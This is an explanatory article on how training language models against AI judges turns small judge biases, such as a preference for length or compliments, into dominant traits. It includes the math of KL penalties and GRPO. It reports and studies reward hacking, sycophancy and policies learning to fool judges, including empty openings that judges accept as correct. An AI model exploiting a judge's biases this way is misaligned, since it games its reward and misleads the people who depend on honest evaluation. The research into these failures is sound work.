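# How training against an AI judge turns the judge's small biases into dominant traits of the trained model

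## How one language model is trained on another's scores

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by assigning a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, drawing one, and repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, which makes it fluent but not yet good at answering questions. They then improve its answers in later stages called post-training. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

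At first the scores came from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters compared pairs of answers and the model learned from their choices. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model received two answers and a written principle and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" to that work. The practice has since become a default in the field.

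The model being trained is called the policy. The judge is the language model whose scores or comparisons serve as the reward in training, or as the measure in a benchmark. Some of a judge's mistakes are biased in one direction, such as toward longer or more confident answers. Training against such a judge can turn a slight bias into a trait that appears in almost all of the policy's answers.

### One training step

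*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that begins with a prompt from a pool of about 117,000 user instructions. The policy, which is the model being trained, answers the prompt eight times. In one case, the policy is Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model. The eight answers differ because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. One may be terse, another may be a bulleted list, and another may open by complimenting the question.

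The judge then reads the prompt with each answer in turn and grades the answer from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues average all ten possible grades, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it, so a judge split evenly between 6 and 7 yields 6.5. This makes the reward finer than a single whole-number grade, so a preference too weak to change that grade still affects the policy's reward.

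Liu and colleagues then update the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which rewards each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the eight scores are 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, which average 6.25. GRPO makes the three answers above the average more likely, especially the 8, and the other five less likely. An answer that scores 6 becomes less likely in this group, but it would become more likely in a group that averaged 4. GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores, so eight answers that the judge can barely tell apart can change the policy about as much as eight that differ greatly. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, that the policy learns nothing from a group only when all the scores are identical.

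The judge gives the whole answer a single score, and training applies that score equally to every word. If the answer that scored 8 opened with a compliment and then gave a correct explanation, the update makes both more likely, regardless of which one raised the score.

Each update changes the policy only slightly, and GRPO limits how large the change can be. The loop then repeats with new prompts and the updated policy. Liu and colleagues run it for up to 1,200 steps, which takes about 120 hours.

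### Three kinds of judge

The oldest kind of judge is a reward model fitted to comparisons. Developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs a single number as a score. They feed it pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a rater (a person or another language model) has already chosen one over the other, and adjust it until the chosen answer tends to get the higher score. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful because, as Lambert notes, adding the same amount to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The reward model gives its score without any explanation.

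A prompted judge needs no training of its own. Someone writes instructions in ordinary language and gives them to a general-purpose model together with the answers. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chatbots. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then name a winner or declare a tie. It must also ignore the order of the two answers and their length. But depth and detail make answers longer, so a judge that faithfully considers them will have some trouble ignoring length.

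A prompted judge can grade answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Comparing takes more computation in training, because eight answers need eight grades but make 28 possible pairs. Liu and colleagues mainly use single grades for this reason.

The third kind, the generative reward model, writes its verdict as text. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, says this text can contain a grade or a comparison, along with reasons and suggestions for improvement. The judge often has something definite to check the policy's answer against. Sometimes this is a reference answer, a solution known to be right, and the judge has to decide whether the two are equivalent. A simple program that matches characters may reject "0.5" where the reference has "1/2", but a language model can usually recognize that they are equal.

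For other tasks, the judge has a rubric, a written list of criteria that it checks one by one. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator requests five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Its looser principles are that the language should be engaging and the answer well organized. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes combining the verdicts on the separate criteria into one number, which serves as the reward. The number of artifacts is easy to check, but whether the language is engaging is a matter of taste, so the reward depends partly on the judge's taste.

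Researchers use these terms more loosely than this division suggests. Lambert also applies "generative reward model" to prompted judges in general, while Liu and colleagues use "LLM-judge" for reward models too. Liu and colleagues train judges of a mixed kind, which follow written instructions but have also learned to imitate a larger model's grades.

### Why developers use AI judges, and where

The most obvious reason to use an AI judge instead of people is price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. One pass through the 117,000 prompts used by Liu and colleagues, with eight answers to each, requires about 936,000 grades. People can't grade the answers in advance, because the policy that generates them changes as it trains. A reward model fitted to human comparisons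 avoids waiting for people during training, because they make the comparisons beforehand, but someone still has to pay for them.

A judge that reasons before it grades can use at least as much computing power as the policy. Liu and colleagues set aside four machines with eight processors each for their reasoning judges, as many as they used to train the policy. These demands have led to interest in small judges. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* counts the judge's running time as a drawback in itself and tests a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

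The other reason is that many tasks have no answer that a simple program can check. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge, because a program can compare the final answer with a key or run the code against tests. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has produced large gains in both fields, but it doesn't work for a short story or a reply to a worried patient. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tasks have no ground truth to check against and that human annotation is expensive. A judge with a rubric offers a way to keep training on them.

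By 2026, researchers were using rubrics and AI judges to train models for creative writing, instruction following, healthcare and help with science, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Large developers use them too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, describes replacing the conventional reward model with a generative one guided by rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy, which is the model being trained, also serves as this reward model, so the same network learns both to write answers and to grade them.

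Lambert reports that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and he expects most large projects to add some eventually. AI judges are most widely used in evaluation, where they score finished models on benchmarks. A model can therefore learn from one AI judge's scores and then have its progress measured by another AI judge.

### The score and what it stands for

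Developers want training to produce better answers, but the algorithm raises the judge's score, which is called the proxy reward when used this way. Wang and colleagues break such a score into the true quality of the answer, the effect of the judge's biases, and noise, but the model being trained receives only the total.

Researchers usually can't measure true quality, so they use a gold standard, a measure they trust more, to find what the proxy reward misses. It can be a panel of human raters, a stronger judge or, where one exists, an exact check. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large openly available model from OpenAI, to produce the grades their smaller judges learned from and later to grade the trained policies. A gold standard that is itself a language model can have its own biases.

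A policy is overoptimized when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold standard falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy may score well on new prompts too, because it has become better at producing what the judge rates highly, but the judge's ratings only approximate the intended goal.

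The traditional safeguard is to keep the policy close to where it started. Developers save a copy of the model from before this stage of training, called the reference policy, and reduce the reward as the new policy moves away from it. This reduction is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is largest for answers that the new policy writes often and the reference policy would almost never write. A weight called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The policy barely changes when β is large, and can concentrate on whatever scores highest when β is small. There is an exact formula for the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty. The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones.

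According to Lambert, the KL penalty is still the most popular control in RLHF, but it is no longer universal. In *Lecture 10* of a course based on the book, he reports that many recipes for models that reason or use software tools now omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Part of the reason is that checkable rewards are much harder to overoptimize than reward models. That reason does not apply to stories or medical advice, but Liu and colleagues, whose rewards come entirely from judges, also train without the penalty by default because they found that it did not improve their results.

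Developers can also use a judge without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, so best-of-n can only select from answers the model already writes, and it usually moves the output less far from the reference policy than reinforcement learning does. But it still optimizes against the judge's score, so answers the judge overrates because of its biases are more likely to reach the user.

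### A slight preference for the longer answer

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while AI preferences have low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, unrelated to any feature of the answer once its true quality is accounted for. A tired rater may mark down a good answer, but is as likely to do this to a short answer as to a long one. Bias is error that consistently favors or penalizes some feature. It becomes exploitable when it favors a feature that the policy already produces often enough for training to reinforce.

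Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. The policy writes two correct and equally clear answers, one 100 words long and the other 150. The extra 50 words make the answer neither better nor worse. A judge with no length bias would choose each answer half the time, but this judge chooses the longer one 55% of the time.

If a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, someone who uses it to compare a few pairs would never notice. Even after a hundred comparisons, a 55 to 45 split could easily be luck. In training, however, length is the only consistent source of difference between the scores of such answers. The same difference can recur across thousands of prompts, while the policy that writes the answers keeps changing in response. The policy might end up favoring longer answers only slightly, roughly as much as the judge does, or it might come to write the longer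 version nearly every time.

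## Four views of what a judge's bias does to the trained model

Researchers disagree about what happens to a model trained against a judge that slightly prefers longer answers, and about what developers should do. One group wants to limit how hard developers train against any judge, and a second thinks ordinary judging mistakes do little harm. A third wants better judges, and a fourth wants to correct existing judges' scores. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and several of the papers below contain evidence against the view they support.

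### Any imperfect score can be overoptimized

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply it to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They argue that a reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that keeps raising its score will eventually give worse answers.

Gao and colleagues give answer length as one example. Suppose a reward model learns from a set of answers in which the longer ones are always better. It may then give longer answers higher scores without limit. Training leads the policy to write answers longer than any in that set, because extra words still raise the score even when they no longer help. They had seen trained policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. They think quality falls mainly because the policy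 moves away from the kind of answers the reward model learned from.

If they are right, developers should limit how far the policy moves and keep checking it against a gold standard. They can also collect human comparisons of the policy's latest answers and fit a new reward model to those comparisons. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formulas predict that repeating this would raise the quality a policy can reach.

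In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem can remain after developers correct a bias in the judge's scores. Training still pushes the policy to raise its score, and the policy can do so by exploiting the judge's other biases. They distinguish this from overoptimization because it can happen after only a moderate amount of training.

The claim that any score fails "if pushed far enough" is hard to refute, since its defenders can always reply that training stopped too soon. A more testable version is that if a policy trains without constraints against an imperfect judge, for as long as developers actually train, its gold-standard score should start to fall while the judge's score is still rising. Runs of that length in which both scores kept rising would count against this version.

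### Most mistakes wash out

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, argue that a policy can learn well from a checker that is often wrong. Their main reason is that the correct updates can outweigh the wrong ones. Suppose a checker's mistakes reverse all the scores in a group, so that the worst answers get the highest rewards. GRPO then pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction. If this happens at random to 20% of groups, the other 80% still push the right way, and the average push is 60% as strong as it would be without mistakes. The average push stays in the right direction as long as mistakes affect fewer than half of the groups. This calculation ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which complicates the result.

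*Rate or Fate?* (2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarize it, gives a more general theory of random error. In this theory, the effect of training depends on the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 50 points, and the policy should still improve, but more slowly than with an error-free checker. The policy should stop learning when the difference is zero and get worse when it is negative.

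In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason. A mathematics answer with the wrong final number can still contain sound reasoning, so rewarding it by mistake may do some good. They think that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. To test this, they rewarded a policy for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. At its best, the policy solved almost as many problems as one trained on correct rewards. It then declined because it went back over its reasoning so many times that it ran out of room before giving a final answer. A penalty for repetition did not prevent this. The experiment supports their point about existing abilities, but the policy's decline looks much like the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues describe.

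Lv and colleagues limit their claims to models that already reason well. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also finds that tolerance for moderate noise varies between models and is generally lower in those whose training scores level off soonest. Plesner and colleagues write that they have not shown robustness to persistent biases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty programming tests, quotes them as saying that real checkers have "asymmetric errors and persistent biases."

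If mistakes cancel out in general, a judge's error rate should predict how well training goes. Two judges that are wrong equally often should produce about equally good models, whether or not their mistakes follow a pattern. A judge that is almost always right should never ruin a model, so a single case in which a rare but consistent mistake ruined one would refute the claim.

### Better judges are the cure

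A policy can exploit only the mistakes its judge makes, and some are mistakes no careful reader would make. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges often accepted "Thought process:" or a lone colon as a correct solution, even when given the reference answer. Optimization does not make such mistakes inevitable. Zhao and colleagues treated them as a defect in the judge and nearly eliminated them by training judges on openings with no real content, marked as wrong.

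Another proposed fix is to have the judge reason before it grades. A judge that first works through what the user asked for may be less influenced by how the answer looks. Liu and colleagues note that developers could then also improve the reward by using more computing power on the judge, much as they already improve answers by letting a model reason for longer.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that reward models fitted to preferences tend to reward length and formatting quirks. They instead give each question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, labeled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, so that a missing fact can lower the score more than awkward style. These rubrics worked better than a fixed list of general criteria. Rubrics also helped judges of every size agree with human preferences, and small judges improved the most. But in the version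 that worked best overall, the judge read the rubric and then gave a single overall score, which leaves some room for the judge's own biases.

Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often easier to fool with empty openings, so a larger judge is not necessarily a better one. Hardening, reasoning and rubrics likewise each need their own evidence that they improve a judge.

If better judges solve the problem, the gap between the judge's score and the gold standard should shrink as judges improve and stay small through long training. This view would be weakened if policies kept learning to exploit new mistakes in strong judges, or if answers got worse even though the judge applied its rubric correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures. Suppose a medical rubric lists every fact that an answer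 should include but has no criterion about false statements. Even a perfect judge would give full marks to a complete answer that also contained a dangerous error, because the fault is in the rubric.

### Known biases can be subtracted

Developers can correct for a consistent bias more easily than for random error because they can predict it. If a judge adds an average of 0.2 points for every 100 words, regardless of quality, developers can subtract the same amount. A 400-word answer that scored 7.0 then drops to 6.2, below a 100-word answer that drops from 6.5 to 6.3.

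Lamparth and colleagues, who are critics of this approach, describe the general recipe. Developers choose a feature, such as length, and take a sample of answers. They estimate how much the score changes with that feature when the other features they measure stay the same, and then subtract the estimated effect:

corrected score = original score − (points per unit of the feature × amount of the feature)

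Some methods fit a curve instead of a straight line to the relationship between length and score, since adding a tenth paragraph may raise the score less than adding a second. Others look for the bias in the reward model's internal activity, or build a reward model with separate parts for length and quality. Benchmarks use a related adjustment called style control, which estimates how often one model would beat another if their answers had the same length and formatting.

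These corrections are appealing because developers can keep their current judge and don't have to reduce training, which could prevent real improvements along with the bias. But developers have to know which features to correct and how much of the judge's preference is a mistake. Longer answers sometimes score higher because they contain more useful information, and deducting points for that would penalize quality.

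The way to test a correction is to train a policy on the corrected score. If the correction works, the policy's answers should show less of the unwanted feature, be at least as good by the gold standard, and show no increase in other biases. If correcting for length makes answers shorter but also worse or more overconfident, subtracting the bias from the score did not solve the problem.

### Where the views agree

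Researchers who warn of overoptimization and those who think mistakes cancel out mostly agree about random error. Gao and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the judge's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise. Quality follows a bell curve, and the noise either follows one too or stays within narrow limits. Answers with higher scores are then better on average, though by less than the difference in score. If the noise follows a bell curve and varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Such noise wastes some of the training, but it cannot make quality fall while the score rises. When Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, they concluded that something other than this noise had to be involved.

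Most real judges make both random and systematic mistakes. The judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time is choosing almost at random, with a slight preference for length. The argument that mistakes cancel out applies to the randomness, and the other three views are mainly about the preference.

A similar distinction resolves the apparent conflict between Plesner and colleagues and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which reports that no level of noise is safe. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two papers add different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues mostly reverse scores at random, whereas the wrong reference answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive* come from the model's own mistakes, so they consistently reward errors that the model already tends to make.

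The remedies are compatible too. Developers can train a judge on its known mistakes, deduct points for length and still stop training early. Subtracting a bias also improves the judge in one respect. Gao and colleagues found larger reward models were more robust to optimization. The views conflict when someone claims that one remedy is enough.

### Five points on which the views part

1. Does the kind of error or its rate decide the outcome? Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, argue that this can mislead, because the policy's answers change during training. The policy can't influence random mistakes, so their rate stays the same. It can learn to trigger a consistent one, so a mistake that affects few answers at first may later affect nearly all of them. Wrongly rejecting good answers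 tends to do less harm, because the policy can often learn to avoid whatever causes the rejection. The rate of error may still be a fair guide when the policy almost never produces the feature that the judge overrates.

2. Does a KL penalty hold the bias back? A small bonus for length may not be worth the penalty for a large change in behavior. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, although they warned that this could depend on their settings. The strength of the penalty also depends on the judge's scale. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β that restrains the policy under one judge may be too weak under another.

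3. Do stronger judges escape the problem? They make fewer mistakes, which leaves the policy fewer to find. But training is a search for whatever scores well, and any mistakes that remain may be harder for developers to notice. Liu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges and found that the resulting answers could also fool the stronger judge they used as the gold standard.

4. What do judge-scored win rates measure? A high win rate may mean that a model gives better answers, or that it has learned what judges like. Using a different judge for the benchmark helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis of nine leading judges whose errors overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. Style control can reduce the problem, but only for the features that it includes.

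5. Does subtracting a bias remove it? If extra words no longer earn points, the policy has no reason to add them. However, features of an answer tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a penalty on length discourages hedges such as "probably" or "in most cases," and reward models tend to favor the more confident answers that remain. The policy might therefore give up length and become overconfident instead. The correction also depends on the sample of answers that developers used to estimate it. Once training has changed how the policy writes, the judge's preference for length may be stronger or weaker than it was in that sample.

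## Why a small consistent preference grows and random error does not

The strength of the KL penalty largely determines whether a judge's 55% preference for longer answers stays slight in the trained policy or becomes almost total. Random error has a much weaker effect, even when it is many times larger than the bias.

### The parts of a score

Take one prompt and one possible answer, and write the judge's score as a sum:

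score = quality + bias × trait + noise

The trait is a feature unrelated to quality, such as opening with a compliment. It equals 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bias is the number of points the judge adds for the trait. Noise is random error that averages to zero. *BA-DPO* (2026), which describes how to train on comparisons from biased annotators, similarly splits a score into what an answer would earn without some attribute and a "tilt" toward that attribute.

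To turn a 55–45 preference into points, we need a rule that links scores to choices. Fitted reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The score difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 55–45 preference has odds of 55/45, or about 1.22. The logarithm of 1.22 is 0.20, so the longer of two equally good answers gets 0.20 more points.

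Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through an even smaller case in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suppose that stress affects some human raters, making them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one kind of answer in a fifth of all judgments. Overall preference for that kind of answer then rises from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits this preference exactly scores such answers 0.12 points higher. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a shift.

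The 0.20 figure applies only to scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. A prompted judge that grades from 0 to 9 uses a different scale, so developers would have to measure its bias directly by having it grade pairs of answers that differ only in the trait.

### The policy that training aims for

Training with a KL penalty tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

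Here π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL term is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of π/π_ref. One policy does best for each prompt x:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(score(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula takes the probability that the reference policy gave each answer y, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

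The proof takes only a few lines in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). Rearranging the formula to express the score in terms of π\*, and putting that into the objective, gives

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. So π\* is the only best policy.

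Now compare two answers that are alike except that one has the trait. Everything they share cancels, and the odds of getting the one with the trait change by a simple factor:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(bias/β)

The same factor applies to the trait as a whole if answers with and without it have the same range of quality and noise. With a bias of 0.20 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. A trait that appeared in half of the answers before training then appears in 88% of answers after it. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 55, and the share rises to 98%.

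| Share of answers with the trait before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% | 99.6% |

The factor also equals (55/45)^(1/β). At β = 1 the policy matches the judge's preference, so an even split becomes 55–45. At β = 0.1 the factor is the judge's odds raised to the tenth power, and at β = 0.02 to the fiftieth.

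Small values of β are common. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 in a GRPO run, although their reward model has its own scale and may not have a gap of 0.20 for any trait. Liu and colleagues trained without a penalty, so β was effectively zero. The best policy then always gives the highest-scoring answer. If the answers are equally good and the judge makes no other errors, that answer always has the trait, however small the bias.

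### Traits that come in degrees

Length isn't a yes-or-no trait, so the bias becomes a number of points per word. Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and follow a bell curve. If 50 extra words earn 0.20 points, each word earns 0.004. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential factor produces another bell curve of the same width, moved to one side. The distance it moves is

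change in average length = points per word × variance of length / β

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, here 2,500. At β = 0.1 the average rises by 0.004 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 100 words, to 300. The typical answer is then longer than about 98% of the reference policy's answers. At β = 0.05 the average is 400 words, and only about three in 100,000 of the reference policy's answers are that long.

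Length has no upper limit in this formula, whereas a yes-or-no trait can't appear in more than 100% of answers. Each halving of β doubles the increase in length. In practice, the growth slows if the judge stops rewarding extra words beyond some point, and it ends at the developers' limit on answer length. The increase also depends on how much answer length varied before training. If the standard deviation were 10 words instead of 50, the same bias at β = 0.1 would add only 4 words.

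### The covariance rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a rule that covers both kinds of trait. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the proof works for any feature that someone can measure in an answer. When training is gentle, meaning that β is large,

change in the trait ≈ covariance of trait and score / β

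Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, in this case across the reference policy's answers to a prompt. (Shapira and colleagues use the symbol β for what is 1/β here.) For a yes-or-no trait that a share p of the answers have, the covariance is

p × (1 − p) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

For a trait at 50% and a gap of 0.20, the covariance is 0.05. At β = 1 the rule predicts a rise of 5 percentage points, to 55%, which agrees with the exact calculation. At β = 0.1 it predicts a rise of 50 points, to 100%, but the exact answer is 88%. The approximation overshoots because p × (1 − p) shrinks as a trait approaches 100%. Getting the exact answer requires applying the rule in many small steps and recomputing the covariance for the changed policy each time.

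The rule favors higher-scoring answers whatever the reason for their score. If complimentary openings come with better explanations, they'll spread even when the judge gives no credit for compliments. They can also spread when the explanations are slightly worse, if the judge favors compliments enough to make up the difference. Suppose answers with the trait are worse by 0.10 points on average and the judge adds 0.20. The remaining gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1 (if the gap is the same throughout), which takes the trait from 50% to 73% and lowers average quality.

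When β is small, average scores can also wrongly predict whether a trait grows or shrinks. The exponential factor weights the highest scores so heavily that a few exceptional answers can outweigh all the rest. Suppose every answer without the trait scores 0. Of those with it, 90% score −0.5 and 10% score 1, for an average of −0.35. At β = 1 the odds of the trait fall by almost a fifth, as expected from the averages. At β = 0.2 they rise about fifteenfold, because the 10% that score 1 now outweigh the other answers.

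Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect with real reward models. They gave a model factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had it write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward model scored agreement higher on average. When they then used best-of-n selection with a different model, drawing more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and less common on the others. This result supports the rule's prediction about direction but does not test the formula for how far a trained policy moves.

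Best-of-n can amplify a small bias even more, because only the ranking of the answers counts. If half of all answers have the trait, a set of eight includes at least one with it 99.6% of the time. When the eight are equally good and the judge makes no other errors, an answer with the trait wins in every such set, whether the judge adds 0.20 points for the trait or 0.002.

### Preference collapse

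The same arithmetic applies when the judge makes no mistakes. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer, 49% prefer another, and a reward model reproduces this split accurately. A policy trained to maximize the reward without a penalty will always give the first answer, because even occasionally giving the second would lower its average score. Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of a minority preference "preference collapse."

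In this example, a KL penalty keeps the trained policy from abandoning the minority answer, but it also preserves the reference policy's biases. The trained policy matches the judge's preferences only if β = 1 and the reference policy gave both answers equally often. Otherwise, the reference policy's bias can outweigh the judge's preference. If the judge prefers the first answer 60–40 but the reference policy gives the second 99 times out of 100, then at β = 1 the trained policy gives the first only 1.5% of the time.

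Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting points were common in the two models they tested, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. When they drew two answers to each prompt, the reference policy often gave one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it tends to shrink as the answer gets longer.

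Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that a 55–45 preference in the reward stays 55–45 in the policy. A slight bias would then stay slight. The unrestricted bonus made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text, so they restricted it to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference policy. By their measure, the restricted version brought policies 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did. But it would also keep a slight preference for *correct* answers slight, and they want this matching only for prompts where people can reasonably differ.

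### Why random error does not build up

A judge that reasons before grading may give the same answer a 6 one time and a 7 the next. The training objective is an average over many grades, so if these errors average zero for every answer, they don't change the objective or the policy that maximizes it.

When the judge can only accept or reject, its errors don't average out to zero, because a mistake can only lower a correct answer's score or raise a wrong answer's. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones gives correct answers half the lead in average score that a perfect judge would. Under a KL penalty, this has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy improves less. This helps explain Gupta and Joshi's finding that random errors slow learning and can also lower final accuracy when developers use a KL penalty or a fixed amount of training.

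Other judges give an answer the same score every time, errors included. Grading the answer again then reveals nothing about the error, and the best policy for that prompt favors the answers that the judge overrates. If the errors are unrelated to quality, they don't reduce quality at a given β, because good and bad answers are equally likely to benefit. But they do increase the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) contains a proof that this divergence depends on the variance of the scores, whatever the source of the variance. If quality and error both follow bell curves with equal variance, half of the movement away from the reference policy comes from the errors. A developer who allows only a fixed amount of movement then gets about 71% of the improvement that an error-free judge would have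 given.

Even that overstates the problem, because the policy has little chance to learn one-off errors. Training covers many different prompts, and a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice. If the judge overrates one particular explanation of why dough rises, the policy may never write it again, and learning to write it wouldn't help with a question about taxes. An opening that compliments the user, however, can raise the score on both questions. If the judge's errors favored the same feature across prompts, they would be a bias toward that feature rather than random error.

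All of this holds only if huge errors are rare enough. If they are not, the KL penalty may fail to protect quality, as the evidence on overoptimization will show.

### Adding up many judgments

Suppose a judge compares N pairs of equally good answers and prefers the longer one 55% of the time. The longer answers should win about 0.1 × N more comparisons than they lose. Chance moves this lead up or down by about √N. After 100 comparisons, the expected lead and the usual effect of chance are both 10. After 117,000 comparisons, one for each prompt in Liu and colleagues' pool, the expected lead is 11,700 and the usual effect of chance is about 342.

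The same growth happens inside the policy, because each comparison pushes it slightly. Over N comparisons, the pushes from bias add up in proportion to N, and those from independent noise in proportion to √N. Noise ten times as large as the bias would hide it in a single comparison, but their totals would be equal after 100 comparisons, and after 10,000 the total from bias would be ten times as large as the total from noise.

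More raters do not solve the problem if they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Adding raters also does not change the average shift in their preferences. An AI judge that grades every answer is an extreme case, because all the grades share its bias. Having it grade each answer several times and averaging the results reduces the noise but not the bias.

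Even completely random rewards have sometimes improved a model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reviews reports of this in Qwen2.5-Math, a model built for mathematics. The gains were less consistent in other model families and mostly vanished when the prompts were general conversations. One proposed explanation is GRPO's limit on the size of an update. If no word's probability may rise by more than 20% in one step, a word at 50% can gain ten percentage points, but a word at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. As *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains, this could favor whatever the model already tends to write. Other researchers dispute that the limit alone explains the gains, and some runs without it also did well. Random rewards may therefore change a policy through the details of the training method, but they cannot single out the traits that a judge likes.

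### How GRPO enlarges small gaps

So far the size of the bias has mattered, because a gap of 0.05 changes the odds much less than a gap of 0.20. GRPO can remove this protection, because it divides by the spread of the scores. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the push for each answer:

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge gives 6.05 to the four with a complimentary opening and 6.00 to the other four. The average is 6.025, so every score is 0.025 away from it, and the standard deviation is also 0.025. Dividing each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1 to the complimentary answers and −1 to the others. The advantages would be the same if the judge had added two points for the compliment.

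Standard GRPO applies the KL penalty after this division. By then, a difference of only 0.05 between the judge's scores has become a gap of 2, which weakens the penalty as much as dividing β by 40 would. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers in a group, the division removes all information except which answer scored higher.

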